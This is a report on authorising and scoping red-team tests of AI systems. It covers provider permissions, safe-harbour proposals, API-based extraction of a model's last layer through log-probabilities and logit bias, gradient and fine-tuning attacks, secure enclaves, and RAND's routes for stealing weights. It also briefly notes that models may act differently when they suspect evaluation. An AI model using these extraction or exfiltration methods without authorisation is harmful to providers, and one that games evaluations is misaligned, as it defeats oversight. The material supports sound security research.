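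Other programmes also treat ways of obtaining model weights as worth reporting. OpenAI's 2024 rules mention possible rewards, "in some very limited cases", for academic research on the disclosure of weights. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, rates *Weights and Layers Disclosure* "Severe" in its catalogue and gives the example of a researcher who retrieves weights by breaking into the servers that run a model. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, nine of the ten policy entries on model extraction accepted it. Ten is a small number, but these entries show that weights are not always off limits to testers. Many companies want to know how their weights could be stolen, even if they do not want the tester to have a copy.

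### Permission to test a product built on someone else's model

A company can authorise outsiders to test only its own systems. Microsoft warns researchers that it "cannot bind any third party" and that other companies may still take legal action. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2025, excludes systems run by contractors, even those with an Anthropic web address. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, but testers have to follow the terms of any third party involved. Someone who finds a flaw in OpenAI's model while testing Copilot has to report it to OpenAI, because Microsoft's programme does not cover it.

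The same limit applies to the helpdesk company, which cannot waive its provider's terms for a red team. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many providers. Its *Red Teaming* policy requires customers to get approval before red-teaming models through the service, because most providers' terms do not support it. The rule covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and any other attempt to make a model behave in ways that violate those terms. Customers who red-team without approval risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole platform.

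Suppose the helpdesk assistant gets its model through OpenRouter, and the red team wants to plant a page with hidden instructions in a copy of the wiki. The company can authorise this because it owns the wiki. It also runs the search on its own machines, so the testers need no one else's permission to check whether the page ranks among the five passages that the application selects. The application then sends the page and an employee's question to OpenRouter, which passes them to the provider. This step makes the test a prompt injection into another company's model, so it needs OpenRouter's approval, even though the testers are only interested in the assistant.

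To apply, the company emails OpenRouter a description of its purpose, the models and providers it intends to test, the techniques and the expected timeline. A decision generally takes five business days, half the working time in a two-week test, so the company should apply before the testers start. It should attach the approval to the rules of engagement. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, a guide to the bounty company's paid tests, recommends listing every third-party AI service in the workflow and any restricted techniques. For the helpdesk assistant, the list would name both OpenRouter and the provider behind it.

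Skipping this step could do more damage than the test itself. If the live assistant uses the same OpenRouter account as the testers, a ban would cut it off for every employee. Automated classifiers also check some prompts, even for customers who have arranged for their data not to be stored. If the classifiers flag the test and the provider restricts the account, later attacks will fail because of the restriction, which could make the assistant's defences look stronger than they are.

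If OpenRouter refuses, the company could instead run a freely available model on its own servers and test the filters, the search and each tool's permissions. The results would be useful but would not show how the commercial model responds to a poisoned page.

Some providers give advance permission for testing. Microsoft's rules encourage customers to test the robustness of AI models within their own accounts, so a helpdesk company using Microsoft's AI services might not need to request permission for much of its test. It would still have to follow its service terms and the bans on denial-of-service attacks and accessing other customers' data.

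### The proposal for a safe harbour

An independent researcher who wants to study a commercial model has no client to authorise the work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that this was holding back research the public needed. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent study of most sensitive flaws. Such terms are meant to stop misuse, but they also restrict researchers who are trying to prevent it. For example, a researcher can't test whether a model will explain how to build a weapon without asking it to, which breaks the rules.

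According to Longpre and colleagues, companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Other researchers responded by choosing milder subjects or sharing results only with people they knew. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so it shows what can go wrong better than it shows how often.

Suspension is a serious threat because leading models, unlike search engines, require an account. People can study many social media posts without the platform's help, but a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked. A researcher who loses an account may have to abandon other projects that depend on the same model. Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these too small and too dependent on the companies' goodwill. They reported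 a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to be admitted.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which companies would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if the researchers followed the company's disclosure policy. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research covers security flaws, and the proposal extended it to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows, including jailbreaks.

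The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension. A legal promise is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model. A company that sees only prompts can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to authorise. Alternatively, companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

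#### Objections

A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and dangerous instructions are just as dangerous whatever reason someone gives for requesting them. Having universities vouch for people would reduce this risk, but it would favour researchers with the right connections, which is one of the faults the proposal was supposed to correct. An appeals process would be open to everyone, but it begins only after the company has closed the account, so a researcher with a month to finish a project might win the appeal too late.

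Publication is also a risk, because a paper about a jailbreak can teach other people to use it. Disclosure policies usually give the company time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes. That works less well for jailbreaks, which may have no complete fix.

A company can promise not to sue outside testers, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging them or make it legal to generate material that is illegal for anyone to possess.

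These arguments are stronger against protecting researchers' accounts than against protecting researchers from lawsuits. A company that has promised not to sue can still close an account if it sees something alarming, so it gives up little by making that promise. Leaving accounts open requires much more trust, and it seems reasonable for providers to want some evidence of who the researcher is.

### What providers have adopted since 2024

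Piao and colleagues found some form of legal safe harbour in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. The 2024 proposal may not have caused the difference, because companies with more complete policies are also more likely to mention AI. HackerOne now includes AI researchers in its explanation of safe harbour, alongside security researchers.

The promises vary in strength. Microsoft treats research within its bounty terms as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives its other site policies where they conflict with permitted research. OpenAI's July 2024 rules came close to the legal half of the proposal, because they protected research on model behaviour that followed the policy. Anthropic's promise covers research "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope while inviting people to report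 them by email. Someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it can't be certain that the promise applies, particularly as Anthropic has sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith.

Providers have made less progress on protecting researchers' accounts. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack whether or not it is part of a valid test. Anthropic commits to acknowledging researchers' reports within three business days, among other things, but not to keeping their accounts open. Anthropic has researchers register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests, and Microsoft asks them to put "MSOBB" in their account names where possible. These identifiers may help a company's staff recognise a test, but they do not guarantee that the account will stay open.

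OpenRouter's approval process is closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, because the company coordinates with providers so that they do not flag approved accounts. But OpenRouter decides which accounts to approve without involving a university or nonprofit, and researchers have to describe their methods before they begin.

Providers have also created more ways for selected people to study jailbreaks. OpenAI invites applications to private campaigns on particular dangers, including one on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program also takes applications and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants have clear permission to attack the model, but the company chooses them and can restrict what they publish.

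## Extracting part of a production model's weights with permission

A rule about a model's weights can cover copying them, changing them, or reading them to design better attacks. Bounty rules on model theft deal with copying, but a contract for a test with closer access has to set rules for all three.

Copying the weights exposes the provider to a loss it can't reverse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and gives misuse and national security as further reasons to guard the weights. A provider can't revoke leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password. The thief can run the copy on private machines, where the provider can't monitor it, update it or switch it off. A confidentiality agreement would let the provider sue the tester, but winning wouldn't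 delete copies that had already spread.

Changing the weights carries other risks. A tester who could alter the live model might spoil its answers for every customer. Working on a separate copy avoids that, but a little further training on harmful examples can remove most of a model's safeguards. The rules therefore need to specify who holds the altered copy and when they delete it.

Testers who only read the weights, to calculate stronger attacks, can work on the provider's machines without taking anything off them. But the resulting attacks may also work on the public product, and detailed measurements may reveal the weights.

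### How a model's scores reveal its last layer

Before 2024, most specialists doubted that anyone could copy weights from a large commercial model just by querying it. Earlier attacks had reconstructed small networks, but usually by feeding in arbitrary numbers, and a language model accepts only tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, showed that one layer could be copied through queries. In a blog post of the same name (2024), they recall finding the method in 2020 but seeing no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models.

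A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length is the model's width. To score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, the last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token. The attack depends on the width being much smaller than the vocabulary. A large model may have a width of several thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

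A toy model with four tokens and a width of two might give these scores for three prompts:

| Token | Secret weights | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For "ran" and prompt A, the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. The tester sees only the scores, not the weights or the hidden vectors. But in every row, the score for C equals the score for B minus the score for A, so prompt C adds no new information. Any further prompt would also give a combination of columns A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank of the table is the number of columns left after removing those that are combinations of others. Here the rank is two, which is the model's width.

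The tester can also learn most of the information in *W* from the scores. Columns A and B, placed side by side, equal *W* multiplied by a two-by-two matrix that holds the two hidden vectors. The tester doesn't know that matrix and can't work it out from the scores alone. For instance, if the provider doubled every number in *W* and halved every hidden vector, the scores would stay the same.

Real models round their numbers, so later columns are never exact combinations of earlier ones. Carlini's team therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. They tested the method on six open models whose widths were public, and it was right or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the team found that the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

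Commercial APIs did not show the scores directly. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to raise or lower a token's score. The team added the same large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual top token. If the bias was 100 and the API reported −1 for a boosted token and −95 for the usual top token, the boosted token's original score was −1 + 95 − 100 = −6 relative to the usual top token. Repeating this with four new tokens each time gives the whole list, which takes about 25,000 requests for one prompt if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Finding the width requires scores for only slightly more tokens than the width itself.

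### What the team recovered

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

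OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. One sentence in the paper suggests that the team also copied the last layer of all five models, but according to the results table, it did not carry out that attack on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights". For ada and babbage, the copied layer matched the real one almost perfectly once the team allowed for the unknown small matrix.

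The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models in the team's checks, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million weights. That is 0.4% of the total, compared with about 2% in the smaller LLaMA 7B. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for what they had taken. The width is informative, though, because it often correlates with a model's total size, which companies had begun to keep secret.

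The result mattered mainly because it proved that precise theft was possible. Carlini's team left open whether it was a greater threat than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. Distillation never recovers the original weights, but it can produce a working model.

### How the team conducted the test

The team obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters. It chose these five models because they were the only production models it could get advance permission to attack. It then worked with OpenAI to check the results and deleted all the data from the attack. At OpenAI's request, it did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. It published the widths of the other three because OpenAI had retired those models and the numbers could no longer do harm.

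Permission made the research better as well as safer. An outsider who measured a width of 1,536 could not have confirmed it, and the odd result for GPT-2 Small shows that the method can mislead even when carried out correctly. The team also limited what it took. It copied the last layer of two old, cheap models, then took only the width of a newer one, which was enough to show that the method still worked. This illustrates the principle in the Japanese guide that testers can gather evidence of a weakness without exploiting it fully.

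Not every researcher could have arranged this. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which may have helped. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing someone there made it easier to get access.

According to the blog post, the team built a working attack in November 2023. In December, it notified every provider it knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack affected them. After the standard 90 days, Google restricted API requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. The paper came out later that month. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its API.

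The restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but extracting ada's last layer would still cost only about $40. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped the attack, but customers use it legitimately, for example to control what a model writes. The team also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the scores, or adding dummy columns to the last layer so that a model appears wider than it is.

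Withholding the GPT-3.5 widths gave OpenAI limited protection because another group had found the same weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The outputs' singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs could have inflated the measurement. The guess is reasonable but far from certain, because babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two.

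Finlayson and colleagues also disagreed about what providers should do, and thought the leak was worth keeping. They argued that knowing the width would not let a competitor rebuild the last layer or improve its own model, while customers could use the same measurements to hold providers to account. Each model's outputs occupy their own region of the space of possible scores, so a customer who collects enough of them can detect that a provider has replaced a model without announcing it. The argument is persuasive for the width alone, but it depends on nobody finding a way to extract more of the model.

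### Later attempts to go further

So far, nobody seems to have extended the attack to a second layer of a production model. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, offers an explanation based on toy networks. In one of them, Khilar designed the inputs to vary in only eight of 64 directions. As a result, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner matrix could change without affecting any output, so queries could not recover them. The unrecoverable share may be smaller in a real model, whose inputs are not restricted in this way, and there is no general proof yet.

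Khilar also tested added noise as a defence. The attack still found the right width when the noise was about as large as the scores, although the error in the copied layer grew in proportion to the noise. A provider could therefore use noise to make the stolen weights less accurate, but would struggle to hide the width without making its API much less useful.

A more exact copy of the last layer is possible in principle. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, which forces the scores onto a curved surface whose shape reveals more about *W*. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that collecting enough outputs to determine that surface would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. For the largest, it extrapolates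 that calculating the surface from those outputs would take thousands of years. The paper also found that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

APIs still leak small details about models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used just one API call to infer the number format in which a model computes its scores. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise format than OpenAI's older models. Such details may interest a competitor, but they are not nearly enough to build a working copy. On present evidence, a thief who wants the whole model would do better to attack the infrastructure that stores it.

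### The case for letting testers see inside

Companies can respond to these findings by giving outsiders as little information as possible. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this makes serious evaluation much harder. Black-box testers can show that a model has a flaw by finding an input that triggers it, but they can't rule a flaw out because no one can try every input.

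A red team may want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box tester can compare answers to many prompts, but another prompt might still trigger the behaviour. A white-box tester can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which politics the user has revealed. If a good classifier can't do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against the behaviour than many balanced answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

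Access to the weights also makes attacks more efficient. The tester chooses a target, such as the first words of a harmful answer, and calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the numbers representing each token would make that answer more likely. Tokens themselves can't change by small amounts, so the software uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished prompt often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

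Further training can reveal abilities that a model has been trained not to show. If training on a few examples gets a model to explain how to commit a crime, its safety training had only suppressed the knowledge. That finding matters to providers that let customers fine-tune their models or worry that the models could be stolen.

Casper and colleagues distinguish full white-box access from "de facto white-box access," in which testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

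| What testers can do | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use the model's probabilities | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate gradients and study the internals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model further | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

De facto white-box access lets a red team read and change a model's weights but not copy them, so it would suit many contracts. But Carlini's attack, published two months after this classification, is a partial exception to the bottom row, because it copied one layer using only probabilities and a logit bias.

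#### Replies

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box testing shows how the system really behaves, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper only partly disagrees with Casper and colleagues, because it leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

Another reply is that testers can develop attacks using open models. Casper and colleagues themselves report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of an open model, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. A red team testing the helpdesk assistant could do the same without asking for its provider's weights. If those attacks fail, though, the assistant's model might still be vulnerable to attacks based on its own gradients.

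Weaknesses that only someone with the weights can find still matter to a company whose attackers don't have them, partly because a white-box tester often ends up with an ordinary prompt. Once someone has published that prompt, anyone can paste it into a chat window.

Security is the most serious objection. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite Carlini's attack as evidence that even grey-box evaluators might uncover a model's design. They add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They still conclude that technical and legal safeguards can probably keep these risks acceptable. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already trust much of this information to employees, who may later leave for a competitor.

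The right level of access depends on what the company wants to claim. Black-box access is usually enough to test whether its helpdesk assistant leaks salaries in response to clever prompts. A provider that says its model cannot help build a weapon is making a much stronger claim, which evaluators would struggle to support if they could only send prompts.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Testers need deeper access more than they used to because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspects an evaluation and differently after release. Sometimes the suspicion appears in the model's written reasoning, where a black-box tester may be able to read it. When it doesn't, testers may have to inspect or alter the model's internal activity during the test.

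Most outside evaluators still can't do that. Charnock and colleagues found that companies usually gave them black-box access, limited technical information and only days to work. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Developers can withhold even black-box access before a release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 in advance.

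The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose interpreting it as three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model with a significant jump in abilities. White-box access with comprehensive information would be for models with a step change in abilities, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Their proposal doesn't bind companies, but it would give evaluators and developers common terms for writing rules of engagement.

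### Supervised access on the developer's machines

A provider can let testers study a model closely while keeping the weights on its own servers. Casper and colleagues describe a research API that runs white-box analyses on request and returns the results. In a variant, testers receive a mock model and mock data, develop their analysis on them without restrictions, and then submit the code for the provider to run on the real versions.

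It is hard to decide which results may leave the server. Suppose the provider of the toy model also showed testers the hidden vectors for prompts A and B. The weights for "ran" are two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*. Prompt A gives *a* + 2*b* = 0 and prompt B gives 3*a* + *b* = 5, so *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, matching the secret column. The hidden vectors remove the ambiguity that limited Carlini's attack. A patient tester who could see the numbers entering and leaving each matrix inside a model could in principle solve for the weights one matrix at a time. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing such products of weights and internal activity may allow reconstruction, but they consider sharing a small subset of the weights themselves unlikely to pose much risk.

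Rules for a research API should therefore list the permitted analyses and limit the volume and detail of what the API returns. A tester who wants to know whether a model represents the user's politics needs the classifier's accuracy and perhaps a few examples, not millions of raw internal numbers. Casper and colleagues want someone to adjudicate when a provider refuses a request on security grounds, because the provider could otherwise use security as an excuse to block an embarrassing test.

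The company can also bring testers into a secure room at its offices, where they can use the weights directly but cannot carry them out, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. This gives testers more freedom than an API and lets them change course quickly, but they have to travel and the company has to find staff to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues list suitable controls from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, a ban on wireless connections from outside devices, escorts, and logs of every file testers open. The contract can also bar testers who have conflicts of interest.

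Both methods let the provider watch the test, which is a problem if the provider might train its next model to pass it. A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Before sending anything confidential, each party checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside.

Google DeepMind tried a double-blind evaluation of a commercial model in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, report that evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini model and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the test, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that Google could not see the responses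 either. One evaluator, AVERI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, with the old open model GPT-2 in place of a secret one.

The Gemini pilot solved the problem of trust between the two sides, but the evaluators still worked from prompts and responses. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would also release selected measurements of a model's internals, with a checkpoint to limit how much information leaves. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the part that takes the measurements.

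Enclaves can also fail. The security company Trail of Bits examined one that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have made it run hostile code while the fingerprint still looked correct. In a model evaluation, a similar mistake might expose the weights or the test questions, so the parties should have the enclave tested before either relies on it.

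## Testing whether a frontier model's weights could be stolen

A thief who wants a whole model would probably have to break into the servers that store it, so companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) need a test that reverses the usual rules. The red team has to target the weights and consider the company's staff, because someone with legitimate access may be the easiest way in.

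The standard reference on the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. They noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", or OC, which combines the attacker's money, skill, staff and existing access.

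| Level | Typical attackers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year |
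| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The scale rates operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency could attack at OC4 or OC5 depending on how badly it wanted the model. RAND puts criminals and disgruntled employees together at OC3, the most mixed level, because defending against them costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a test at OC3 should include both a break-in from outside and a theft by an insider.

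Each attack level, such as OC3, has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 3, for example, can probably stop an attack at OC3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Security Level 5. The experts disagreed sharply about the strongest attacks. Some thought the measures for Security Level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an attack at OC5.

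### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine classes. Each class requires different permissions from the rules of engagement.

| Class of attack | Example | What a realistic test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day") | Permission to run hostile code on company machines |
| Compromising credentials | Deceiving an employee, or cracking a password | Permission for social engineering and the use of stolen logins |
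| Undermining access control | Using a back door in the login system | Permission to attack the login system itself |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less protected copy of the weights | A scope that covers the whole network |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting machine-learning software, or extracting weights through an API | Access to the software that trains and runs models |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, or picking up signals that equipment leaks | Surveillance equipment and legal advice |
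| Physical access | Entering a data centre, or planting a malicious device | Permission to enter buildings |
| Supply chain | Tampering with a supplier's code | The supplier's consent |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired | Real or simulated approaches to staff |

The rules for testing a helpdesk assistant would leave large gaps in a test of weight theft. They would exclude bribery and much credential theft if they banned deceiving staff, and physical attacks if they banned entering buildings. Testers also could not attack most suppliers without their agreement. No contract could authorise everything on RAND's list, which includes extortion, armed break-ins and a military takeover. For attacks like these, testers can only start with the access that the attack would give them.

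RAND also asked experts to estimate how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher one for OC4 or OC5, so a company that tests itself only against criminals may miss them. The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking but differed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. Cautious rules tend to exclude tests in these same areas, and the disagreement makes expert opinion a poor substitute for those tests.

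### What a thorough test would permit

At Security Level 3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding. The company gives the team the system's design and code, and employee credentials so it can imitate an insider. The team can generally get any other access it needs to test more of the system. At Level 4, the team also needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

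RAND recommends protecting the weights with several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Level 3 requires two layers, Level 4 requires four, and Level 5 requires eight. Testers examine each layer separately and count any one failure as a failure of the whole system. They need a starting position behind the outer layers to test an inner one without first breaking through. European bank testers call this kind of help a leg-up.

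Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, proposed that experts write detailed specifications for such tests. They say that companies can usually buy red teaming that imitates attackers at OC3 and some at OC4, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. A specification could bring tests closer to OC5 by giving testers some of what a state would have: insider credentials, the network access a successful zero-day attack would provide, physical access to facilities, and full knowledge of the system.

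Under the proposal, testers might run malicious code, deploy malware, deceive staff, test physical security and use "real or simulated human intelligence". The company's own security team would not know about some tests, so that the testers could see whether it noticed them. The specification would state the budget and how many years of expert work the test requires. It would set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest.

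Gekker and colleagues warn that red teaming can give a false sense of security, because companies often underfund the testers, restrict their methods or have no way to enforce repairs. They give no figures for how often this happens, but the reasoning is sound. If a company forbids its testers to approach staff and they fail to reach the weights, the test shows little about whether an attacker could succeed by first phoning an employee. A vague specification would let the company claim that it had passed anyway, but Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that some companies would refuse to use a very rigid one.

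### How experts ranked the proposal

Gekker and colleagues list the specification second among the most cost-effective of 68 projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated how important the projects were, seven others estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted existing efforts. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The specification scored 1.27, the third-highest result counting a project on auditing AI companies that scored 1.74. The researchers put the auditing project on their separate list of the ten most important projects, for which it also qualified. The specification did not make that list, as its importance score was 18, about half that of the project in tenth place.

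The scoring method gives great weight to a few enthusiastic experts. The researchers converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The specification averaged 18, so at least one expert gave it a 5. If all 14 experts rated it and one of the 5s had been a 4, its average would have fallen to about 11.6 and it would have dropped from second place to fourth. The experts also disagreed about it more than about most projects. The ranking shows that some specialists consider the specification good value, but its exact position is not reliable.

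Three of the twelve authors also have a financial interest, because they work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI companies and governments. Two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. According to the disclosure statement, specifications for top-tier red teaming could expand Irregular's market, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the proposed test. He also co-authored the 2024 report that the attacker scale comes from, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's web page about that report.

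RAND managed the conflict through a review by people with no financial interest in the organisations that the recommendations might affect. After the reviewers had read the full disclosure, RAND asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The disclosure statement doesn't include their answers, and RAND employs several of the authors. The conflict is a reason to put less weight on the ranking. It matters less for the main argument, that a test can't measure resistance to methods it forbids, because readers can check that argument for themselves.

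### Proving a route without taking the weights

To steal a model, someone has to enter the company's network, reach a machine that can read the weights, open them and move them out. A red team can demonstrate all of this without holding a copy of the weights.

For the first three steps, the testers can stop once they have shown they have access. They might record that their account has permission to read the file, note the file's name and size, and leave it unopened. But if they stop there, nobody learns whether copying the file would have set off an alarm, or whether the copy could have been moved outside the organization.

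RAND recommends two tests of the final step of a theft, getting the data out, for systems at Security Level 4. In the first, which some specialists call blue-dye testing, software inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. In the second, a team starts on the server that stores the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. Neither test requires sending the actual weights.

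The team could instead send a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the same size, format and protections as the weights. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the testers send out 50 gigabytes of random data in an hour. At that rate, a thief could remove the whole model in 20 hours. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief could first shrink each one to 4 bits and finish in five hours. RAND says a model shrunk this way still performs decently. But a monitoring system that ignores 50 gigabytes might react to 200, so a full-size decoy gives a more convincing result.

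The decoy has to be as hard to steal as the real file. If the company encrypts its weights, it should encrypt the decoy the same way, and the testers should have to show that they could get the key. Any limits on output should also apply to the decoy. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Sending out a terabyte would take nearly three centuries, so the testers would concentrate on finding a way around the limit.

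RAND also describes a honeypot, a decoy meant to reveal intruders. The company puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee can access, and any attempt to open the file triggers an alert. Stealing the fake file doesn't prove that a red team could reach the real weights, because the company left that server poorly protected on purpose. According to RAND, many experts believe that honeypots don't work. A red team could help determine whether one works at a particular company by opening the file and timing the response.

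Using a decoy also protects the company from its testers' mistakes. If a tester lost a laptop holding a copy of the real weights, the test itself would have caused the company to lose control of them.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that deals with protecting weights. It applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the lead drafters assumed there would be five to 15 such providers. The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

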